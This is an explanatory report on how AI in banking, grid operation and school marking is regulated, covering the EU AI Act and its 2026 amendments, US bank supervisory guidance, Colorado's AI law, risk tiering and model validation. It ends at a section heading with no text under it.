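# AI in finance, energy and education: rules on auditability, accountability and risk management

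## What is regulated, by whom, and with what force

Artificial intelligence (AI) in banking, energy and education comes under two layers of rules. The older layer is the law specific to each sector, and the data protection and anti-discrimination law that applies to nearly every organisation. The newer layer regulates AI itself, chiefly through the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a handful of American state laws. Together, these rules can require an institution to assess a system's risks, test it, keep records, give reasons for decisions, keep people in charge, name who is accountable for the results and allow outside checks.

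Governments ask more of finance, energy and education than of most sectors because a wrong output from an AI system can badly hurt someone who had no say in choosing it. An error in a lender's model can deny a family a mortgage, a bad instruction in a control room can cut the power to a hospital, and a wrong mark can decide whether a pupil gets a university place. The person affected often cannot tell that software was at fault. A refused applicant, for example, sees only the refusal.

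Three hypothetical systems illustrate the duties. A bank has built its own credit model, which uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default within a year. The bank refuses the loan if that probability exceeds a threshold. A grid operator has bought a switching adviser from a vendor. When a power line fails, the adviser uses data from the network's sensors to propose a sequence of switch operations that would restore supply by another route, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. A school subscribes to an essay marker, which a vendor built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). It proposes a mark and comments for each essay, and a teacher can change both before the pupil sees them. None of the three systems takes actions itself. If the operator let the adviser work the switches through the control software, the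 adviser would become an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text or a score.

### Auditability, accountability and risk management

A system is auditable if someone outside the team can later use the system and its records to check what it did and why. For the credit model, this means a bank examiner could pick one refusal from last March and recover the model version, the input data, the score and the cut-off in force that day.

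Accountability means that an identified person or body must answer for a system's results and bear the consequences. An institution can have accountability without auditability, or the reverse. Perfect records do little for a refused applicant if the bank and its data supplier blame each other. A head teacher may take full responsibility for a mark but not know what to correct, because they cannot find out how the marker arrived at it.

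Risk management is the routine of identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, putting controls in place and checking that they work. The amended AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A switching error on a power grid that might happen once in ten years can therefore deserve more attention than a weekly mistake in comments on student essays.

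### "AI" and "Super Intelligence"

Legal definitions of AI are broad. Under the EU Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The US Code similarly defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

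On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives its number as 14434. Statutes keep the old term. The order defines the new term by reference to the existing definition of AI in the US Code, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the change of name brings no new systems under any rule. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

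The term "superintelligence" can mislead, because AI developers usually use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while a bank regulator writing about "SI" means ordinary credit scoring and fraud detection. Giella found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The rest of this report uses "AI" for both terms.

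### Four kinds of rule

The consequences for an institution that ignores a rule depend on the kind of rule. Statutes and regulations bind everyone within their scope, and an authority or court can penalise a breach directly. Examples include the AI Act and the American law that requires lenders to send rejected applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice.

Licence conditions bind only the firm that holds the licence. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, can fine an electricity network company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching a licence condition. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has a comparable power to fine exam boards that breach the conditions of their official recognition. These conditions rarely need to mention AI to cover its use. If a condition requires a company to run a safe network, the company is as responsible for an AI tool that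 advises on switching as it is for a faulty electrical transformer.

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of sound practice, and is not itself enforceable law. A recent example comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks, on how to look at a bank's use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new regulatory expectations. Its advice comes mostly in the form of things a bank "may" do. (The OCC wrote it with the help of AI.)

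A bank cannot safely disregard the guidance. It indicates that examiners are likely to ask about the consequences of automated decisions, the degree of human oversight, testing and vendors. An examiner who is dissatisfied with the answers cannot cite the bank for violating the guidance, but can still turn to the underlying law on safe and sound banking.

Standards bodies and similar organisations issue voluntary standards. Two that AI teams often use are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A voluntary standard can gain legal weight. Under EU product law, a provider that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is therefore the easiest way to comply, which helps explain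 why late standards could delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The word "standard" in a document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. In the US electricity sector, for example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes reliability standards that bind grid operators once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day.

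### Who is in charge

The table lists the main uses of AI in each sector and the main bodies that oversee them. It leaves out many specialised regulators, such as those for nuclear power.

| Sector and main AI uses | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance:** credit decisions, fraud detection, payments, customer service, trading, risk management | OCC, Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (banks); Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (consumer lending); Securities and Exchange Commission (securities markets); state regulators | European Central Bank (largest euro-area banks); national financial supervisors | Prudential Regulation Authority (soundness of banks and insurers); Financial Conduct Authority (treatment of customers, markets) |
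| **Energy:** forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, fault prediction, switching advice, trading | FERC (interstate transmission, wholesale markets); NERC (grid reliability); state utility commissions (local networks, retail prices); Transportation Security Administration (pipeline security) | National energy regulators; national cybersecurity authorities; AI Act authorities | Ofgem (networks and suppliers in Great Britain); Department for Energy Security and Net Zero; Health and Safety Executive |
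| **Education:** marking, admissions, tutoring, exam monitoring, warnings that a pupil may drop out | State education departments; school districts; US Department of Education (civil rights, pupil records) | National or regional education ministries; data protection authorities; AI Act authorities | Department for Education; Ofqual (exams in England); Ofsted (school inspection in England); Information Commissioner (personal data) |

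Finance is the most closely supervised of the three sectors. Examiners return to large banks year after year and can ask to see a particular model. Grid operators also face audits, but these developed around reliability and cybersecurity, and AI is a recent addition. In American schools, the district that buys essay-grading software often also writes the local rules for its use, so it follows rules it wrote itself.

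Under the EU's AI Act, the national supervisor that already oversees a financial institution normally also enforces the Act where the institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, though a member state may choose another authority. For grids and schools, each country designates a "market surveillance authority" to enforce the Act.

The essay marker could fall under yet another supervisor. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises the marker if the language model's developer sells it, but a national authority does if an independent vendor built it on another company's model.

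### The structure of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to all sectors and scales its duties to risk, which it judges mainly by a system's purpose. It bans a short list of practices, such as inferring pupils' emotions in schools (with narrow medical and safety exceptions). Its detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. Some are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, marking and the safety of the electricity supply; lawyers call these "stand-alone" systems. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Chatbots and AI-generated media carry lighter disclosure duties, and general-purpose models have their own chapter. Most other software is subject to little more than a duty to support staff's understanding of AI.

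Duties also depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The bank that built its own credit model is both. The grid operator and the school are deployers, and their vendors are the providers, who do most of the design, testing and documentation. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used within it, so it applies to an American bank that scores applicants in Ireland from an office in New York.

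The maximum fines have three levels:

- For a banned practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- For breaches of most duties of providers and deployers, €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.
- For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher.

For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies instead. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million for failing in a deployer's duties, while a marking start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. The 2026 amendments give a similar concession to "small mid-caps", a category of firms with fewer than 750 employees, except for banned practices. These amounts are ceilings. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and decide how far public bodies, such as state schools, can be fined.

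### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The detailed high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Those embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amending law did not change the start date of the bans, which have applied since February 2025.

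Lawmakers explained the delay in the recitals, the explanatory opening, of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity were all late, and lawmakers argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. The lateness is hard to dispute. Hanane Taidi heads the TIC Council, whose members would do much of the independent assessment and so had reason to want an early start. Yet Taidi told Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that the system could not fully function until they did.

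Critics mostly objected to who would bear the consequences of the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called the plan a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy under which a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The European consumer organisation BEUC saw the plan as deregulation that would almost exclusively benefit large technology companies. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" but feared for fundamental rights while the technology moved so fast, according to a summary by ANSPDCP, the Romanian authority. They wanted to keep the original timetable or, failing that, make the delay as short as possible, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026).

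The critics won some changes to the details but lost on the length of the delay. The authorities had warned that the movable deadline in the Commission's proposal would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law has fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready by then. Negotiators also restored a "strict necessity" test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

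The treatment of existing systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. A high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, an exemption the data protection authorities had opposed since 2021. A bank that puts its credit model into service in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk duties for years. How long is unclear, because lawmakers explained the exemption in terms of "units" of the same "type and model", which fits products such as lifts better than software that a bank retrains every few months. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. That deadline should apply to an essay-marking system in a state school wherever national law counts the school as a public authority.

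The extensions do not change the substance of the Act's risk-based framework, as the Dutch-Belgian law firm Loyens & Loeff observes, but other parts of the Omnibus do reduce some requirements. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The definition of a safety component is also narrower and no longer covers software that only assists users or optimises performance. The vendor of the switching adviser could probably not rely on this exclusion, because a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, and a wrong switching sequence can electrocute a repair crew.

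### Sector law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Existing law applies to whatever tool an institution uses, and the OCC's framework likewise leaves a bank's underlying legal obligations unchanged when it uses AI. One clear advantage over the European approach at the end of 2026 is that an American bank using a credit model must already give refused applicants reasons, under a statute from the 1970s, while the EU's high-risk duties are still a year off. The weakness is that protection depends on the strength of the older law in each sector. Lending law is extensive, but no comparable federal statute gives a pupil the right to reasons for a mark.

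Regulators also have to decide how far their older rules extend. For much of 2026, federal bank agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance, including their guidance on models, while a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Six weeks later, the OCC issued a new framework that covers agents but is not enforceable.

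The United Kingdom has likewise left AI largely to its existing regulators, who apply their own statutes, licences and guidance. A British bank or exam board therefore deals first with its usual supervisor. If the output of its AI system is used in the EU, it must also consider the AI Act.

### Colorado's AI law

American states have begun to add their own laws, but these can be unsettled. Colorado has passed two versions of its AI law, and neither is in force as of December 2026. The original, passed in May 2024, was one of the first broad state laws on AI and required reasonable care from those who built or used high-risk systems. Its start date slipped from February to 30 June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The original never took effect,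 and the replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), as well as its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Companies must still disclose their use of such tools and keep records. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group,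 objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue and that many of the industries most likely to use these tools are exempt.

Federal pressure on Colorado continued after the state repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In July, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the ban, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

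The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The draft of 6 October kept the January start, and in a covering letter the attorney general promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Banks and technology firms also wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The Chamber has a point about the promise, because a later attorney general could drop it without any change to the law.

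Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists lending and education among the decisions the law covers. The credit model therefore seems clearly covered, unless an exemption applies to the bank. Coverage of the essay marker is less certain, since it depends largely on whether one mark decides anything important for the pupil. The switching adviser makes no decision about an individual consumer, and Colorado leaves it to the reliability standards and the utility regulators.

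## Assessing risk and deciding which uses get the strictest controls

A big bank cannot test every chatbot as thoroughly as the model that decides mortgage applications, so it sorts its systems by risk. It starts from an inventory of its models or AI uses, which lists each system's owner, purpose, risk level and status. Staff describe each system and apply a set of criteria to the description to assign a risk level. That level determines how much testing the system needs, who must approve it and how often someone reviews it.

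The entry for the credit model might name the head of consumer lending as owner and give the model's purpose as estimating the probability of default on personal loans. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework lists other details a bank may record before deployment, including who or what may start the system, which data it can reach and what it is not designed to do. The last of these can become useful years later, for example when the credit card department wants to use the loan model.

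Inventories are mostly good practice rather than a legal requirement. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US bank agencies describe them only as "common industry practice". The AI Act puts no general duty on deployers to list all their AI. A school still needs some kind of list, because it cannot tell whether it has a high-risk system without knowing which tools its teachers have signed up for.

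### The EU's list of purposes

Article 6 of the AI Act makes a stand-alone system high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The provider sets that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For the three sectors, the main entries are:

- evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
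- acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water
- deciding admission to schools, universities and training, or assigning people to them
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a pupil's further learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can get access to
- detecting prohibited behaviour, such as cheating, during tests

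Which uses are covered depends heavily on the exact wording. A model that scores companies for business loans falls outside the credit entry, and one that prices car insurance falls outside the insurance entry. A model that forecasts tomorrow's wind output is probably not a safety component under the narrowed definition, because a bad forecast normally makes the grid operator spend more on reserve power but doesn't hurt anyone.

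The fraud exception, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) sets out for the leasing industry, lets a bank block stolen cards without taking on the full set of high-risk duties. It is harder to defend when a fraud model wrongly flags an honest applicant, who can lose a loan just as surely as someone with a low credit score, even though only the scoring model counts as high-risk. The bank could not use the exception for its credit model, because estimating the probability of default is evaluating creditworthiness, whatever else the bank does with the result.

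A system on the list can still escape the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act allows this in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
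- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

One example of pattern detection in the Act's recitals is software that compares a teacher's finished marks with the teacher's usual marking and flags inconsistencies. The essay marker would not qualify on this ground because it proposes a mark before the teacher has decided on one.

The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The credit model does this, so it cannot be exempt. The essay marker is less clear, because marking one essay evaluates a piece of work, but tracking a pupil's weaknesses over a year looks much more like profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning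 to the authorities if they ask.

### Banned uses in education

The Act bans a few uses regardless of testing or oversight. One is inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in schools and universities. A school cannot, for example, use a camera that rates how interested each pupil looks.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat exam software that follows a candidate's gaze to detect hidden notes as outside the ban on emotion recognition, because it infers no emotion. The same software would become illegal if it also reported that the candidate seemed nervous. Even without that feature, it is a high-risk system because Annex III lists the detection of cheating. The essay-marking software could label an essay as angry without breaching the ban, because the wording of an essay is not biometric data.

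A newer ban also matters to schools, though lawmakers did not write it for them. According to Orrick, since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited "nudifier" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

### What the EU requires once a system is high-risk

Once the Act's detailed duties start, a high-risk system will need a risk management process under Article 9. This duty falls on the provider and lasts as long as the system does. The vendor of the essay marker would go through roughly these steps:

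1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when schools use the marker as intended. It might, for instance, mark down pupils who write in a second language.
2. Estimate how serious those risks are, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. A tired teacher who accepts thirty proposed marks unread is an obvious case.
3. Add any risks that show up in data from schools already using the marker.
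4. Adopt measures against the risks, then test whether they work.

The vendor must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, for example by retraining an essay-marking system on a wider range of essays. It must add controls for risks it cannot remove, such as sending unusual essays to the teacher without a proposed mark. It must also give schools the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable in the vendor's judgment. Article 9 also requires the vendor to consider effects on people under 18, who are nearly everyone affected by a school product. A bank can include these steps in the risk procedures that other EU law already requires.

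Article 27 also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one for most Annex III systems. Every deployer must do one for systems used in credit scoring or in life and health insurance. The bank and a state school are therefore covered, and a private school probably is too. The grid operator is not covered, even if the state owns it, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure.

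The school would describe how it will use the marker, for how long and how often, which pupils the marker is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It would also describe how teachers will oversee the marker and what the school will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The school may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, but must update it when the facts change. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the school must abandon its plan, so a school could complete the assessment even if it described a serious risk and planned a weak response.

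### Materiality in American banks

American bank agencies assess risk by starting from what the bank depends on. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the revised guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's own bulletin, OCC (2026), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so these models now come under the general principles.

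Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's job is, which is a matter of judgement. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. Either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to warrant more rigorous oversight.

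The bank then considers materiality together with inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. If the bank replaces a simple statistical credit model with a neural network, inherent risk rises because the new model is more complex, but materiality stays the same because the loans and the purpose have not changed. If the bank builds an equally complex network to predict how many customers will visit each branch, it may classify the model as immaterial. It would then need to do little more than keep the model on its list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material.

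SR 26-2 provides no formula for combining these judgements. *Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, identifies two main approaches among financial firms, scorecards and decision trees. The choice can change a model's tier. For example, a bank might rate exposure, purpose and inherent risk from 1 to 5, add the scores and put models with 11 points or more in its top tier. A small, simple model that calculates the capital regulators require the bank to hold might then score 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 and miss the top tier. A decision tree whose first question is whether a model serves a regulatory requirement would put it there immediately. The tree is closer to SR 26-2, under which purpose alone can make a model material. But it could also put dozens of minor regulatory models in the top tier, all needing the same few validators.

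The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly problems for the bank, such as losses, errors in financial reports and bad management decisions. It largely leaves out harm to a wrongly refused applicant unless the refusal also costs the bank money, though lending law protects that applicant.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, AI agents, and simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income would not count as a model, even though it could turn away as many people as the credit model.

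### The OCC's framework

The OCC's framework of 4 November mostly addresses the generative systems and agents that SR 26-2 leaves out. It groups sixteen components, or areas of control, under six pillars. Two components appear under more than one pillar.

| Pillar | Question for the examiner | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose? | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
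| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions? | Cybersecurity; data governance; privacy; compliance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system, and who is accountable? | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep critical services going? | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
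| Assurance | What evidence is there that the controls still work? | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to decide or act the bank has given the system) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also consider whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and which other systems depend on the result.

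The document also defines risk tiers and gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into them. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners are to adjust their work to the materiality of each use, and they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, the bank handles it as a compliance problem, just as it would if a clerk had made the mistake.

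Many smaller banks may first hear about risk tiers from their state. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### The NIST framework

Grid operators and schools have no counterpart to the OCC's document, and many American organisations outside banking begin with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework has four functions:

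- Govern sets up policies, roles and a culture of attention to risk.
- Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- Measure tests and tracks the risks.
- Manage decides which risks to deal with first, and how.

Organisations sort AI uses by risk mostly under the NIST framework's Map and Manage functions. NIST does not prescribe risk levels or say how much risk is too much, so an organisation that follows the framework may still have to design its own tiers. Banks also have a framework for their own sector, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury issued in February 2026 along with a glossary of AI terms. These are the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*).

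### The three systems compared

The OCC has no authority over power grids or schools, but its factors are general enough to try on all three example systems.

| System | EU AI Act | OCC factors |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model | High-risk. Profiling rules out the exemption. | High. A refusal has serious consequences, and the model decides it automatically. |
| Switching adviser | Probably high-risk, as a safety component. | Potentially fatal consequences, but little transfer of agency while an engineer carries out each step. Higher if the adviser works the switches itself. |
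| Essay marker | High-risk, for homework and final exams alike, unless the exemption applies. | Fairly low for homework that a teacher reviews. Higher for marks that decide university places. |

The credit model ranks at the top under both methods. As a conventional statistical model, it falls mainly under SR 26-2, where a large loan portfolio would also make it material. The other two systems show how the methods differ on human oversight. Oversight by an attentive engineer or teacher can justify a lower classification under the OCC's factors. Under the EU Act, oversight is mainly a requirement that applies once a system is classified as high-risk, and giving a person the final decision does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk list.

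The EU rules and the OCC's factors differ most on a system that is not in the table, an AI agent that a bank lets move customers' money between accounts. Annex III does not list payments, so moving money would not by itself make the agent high-risk in the EU, but under the OCC's factors it would be one of the bank's riskiest systems.

The EU's list is easier to apply and harder to evade, since a provider cannot lower the classification just by adding a nominal reviewer. The OCC's approach is better suited to uses that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but it relies on the bank to be honest about how much its reviewers do. Neither has much of a record yet, because the EU's high-risk duties have not started and the OCC's framework is a month old.

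### Misclassification

A classification can be wrong because the category is too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of AAA credit ratings in the early 2000s, when markets and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, even though the label covered both good corporate bonds and complicated securities built from pools of riskier debt. It also warns that such errors can compound over time and create blind spots. An inventory with a single low-risk category for "customer service chatbots" could lead to a similar mistake, because one chatbot may only give branch opening hours while another can change the address where the bank sends a new card.

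Institutions also have reasons to give a system a low risk classification. A high one brings testing, paperwork and delay for the department that wants to launch the system. If the classification is too low, much of the harm may fall on a refused applicant or a badly marked pupil. The same department often supplies the facts on which the classification depends. It can get too low a classification without lying, for example by describing a marking system as "supporting" teachers and leaving out that most of them accept its marks.

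The EU has some protection against this. A market surveillance authority can re-examine a system that its provider called low-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties. But the authority has to find the system first. The database helps only when a provider acknowledges that its system is on the Annex III list and claims the exemption. A provider that doesn't think its system is on the list won't register it, so the authority will have no entry to check.

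American banks are examined regularly, but the threat of enforcement has weakened. Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework is enforceable. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have also raised the threshold for formal supervisory criticism in general, leaving banks with more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. An examiner who thinks a bank has ranked a model too low may therefore have little power to force a change until the likely harm is serious. The more dependable check is inside the bank. SR 26-2 describes "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed, and these experts can question its risk level as well as its mathematics.

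Classifying every AI use as high-risk would be a poor solution. A bank that validates its branch-visit forecast as carefully as its credit model has less time for the credit model, and staff who expect months of review for a harmless tool may not add it to the inventory.

### Uses that become riskier after approval

A correct classification can go out of date. A school might buy the essay marker for homework and, after a good first year, let it count towards final grades. The software is the same, but a wrong mark now matters far more. Under the OCC's approach, a bank may reassess a use after a material change. SR 26-2 likewise advises extra analysis and a review of existing controls before a bank extends a model beyond its original application. In the EU, the list already covers the homework marker, but the school would have to update its fundamental rights assessment. A school that used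 an ordinary chatbot to mark exams might legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

Growth in a model's use is harder to catch than a change of purpose, because it may happen without anyone deciding on it. A bank might approve a model for 200 small overdrafts a month and find three years later that it handles 20,000. When the bank approves the model, it can record a limit in the inventory, such as requiring a new classification once the model covers more than $50 million of lending. Staff can then check a number instead of having to notice a gradual change.

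Risk can also build up across systems that are each unimportant. Five immaterial models may all take income data from the same supplier, so one error in the data makes all five wrong at once. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing this combined risk as well as the risk of each model. The OCC's framework, which covers the newer generative systems and agents, implies no requirement to add up AI risk across the bank. This looser approach is odd, since a bank's chatbots, drafting tools and agents may well all run on the same company's language model.

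## Checking that a system works before and during use

Once a bank has ranked its models by risk, it has to validate the important ones, which means assessing whether each model is sound, performs as expected and is fit for its intended use. American supervisors have published advice on validation since at least 2000. Grid operators' methods come from weather and demand forecasting, while exam boards' methods come from the old practice of having two people mark the same script.

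### How a bank validates a model

US guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To check conceptual soundness, a validator reviews the model's design, including the developers' choices of data, variables and assumptions, and looks for weak points. Suppose the developers of the credit model trained it on loans made from 2019 to 2023, then tested it on borrowers they had held back (an out-of-sample test) and on loans from 2024 (an out-of-time test). One weak point is that the data include only the 2020 recession, when government payments helped many borrowers keep up with their loans. If the model is a neural network, there is little theory to check, so the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies suggest alternatives, such as measuring how much each input affects the score or comparing the results with another model's.

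Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of defaulting within a year, about 40 should default. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 52 or so, so 70 defaults would point to a fault in the model or a change in the economy. The validator separately checks whether the model ranks borrowers correctly by risk. If a recession doubled everyone's risk, the ranking could stay perfect even though every predicted probability was half what it should be.

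For lending, this comparison is seriously incomplete because the bank sees outcomes only for the people it lent to. A reliable applicant whom the model wrongly refused never shows up as an error. Some lenders collect part of the missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants who fall below the cut-off, or by buying data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Both methods cost money, and a bank that only wants to limit its losses has little reason to pay for them.

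Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks while the model is in use, because products, customers and markets change. Validation normally comes before first use, but SR 26-2 allows for urgent cases. A bank that needs a new model before validation is finished can cap the lending the model is used for, monitor it more closely and tell its users what has not been validated yet.

Checking a model depends on effective challenge, meaning critical review by independent experts, and the staff who use the model are a poor substitute for them. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) points out that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on volume will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many.

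### How SR 11-7 became the standard

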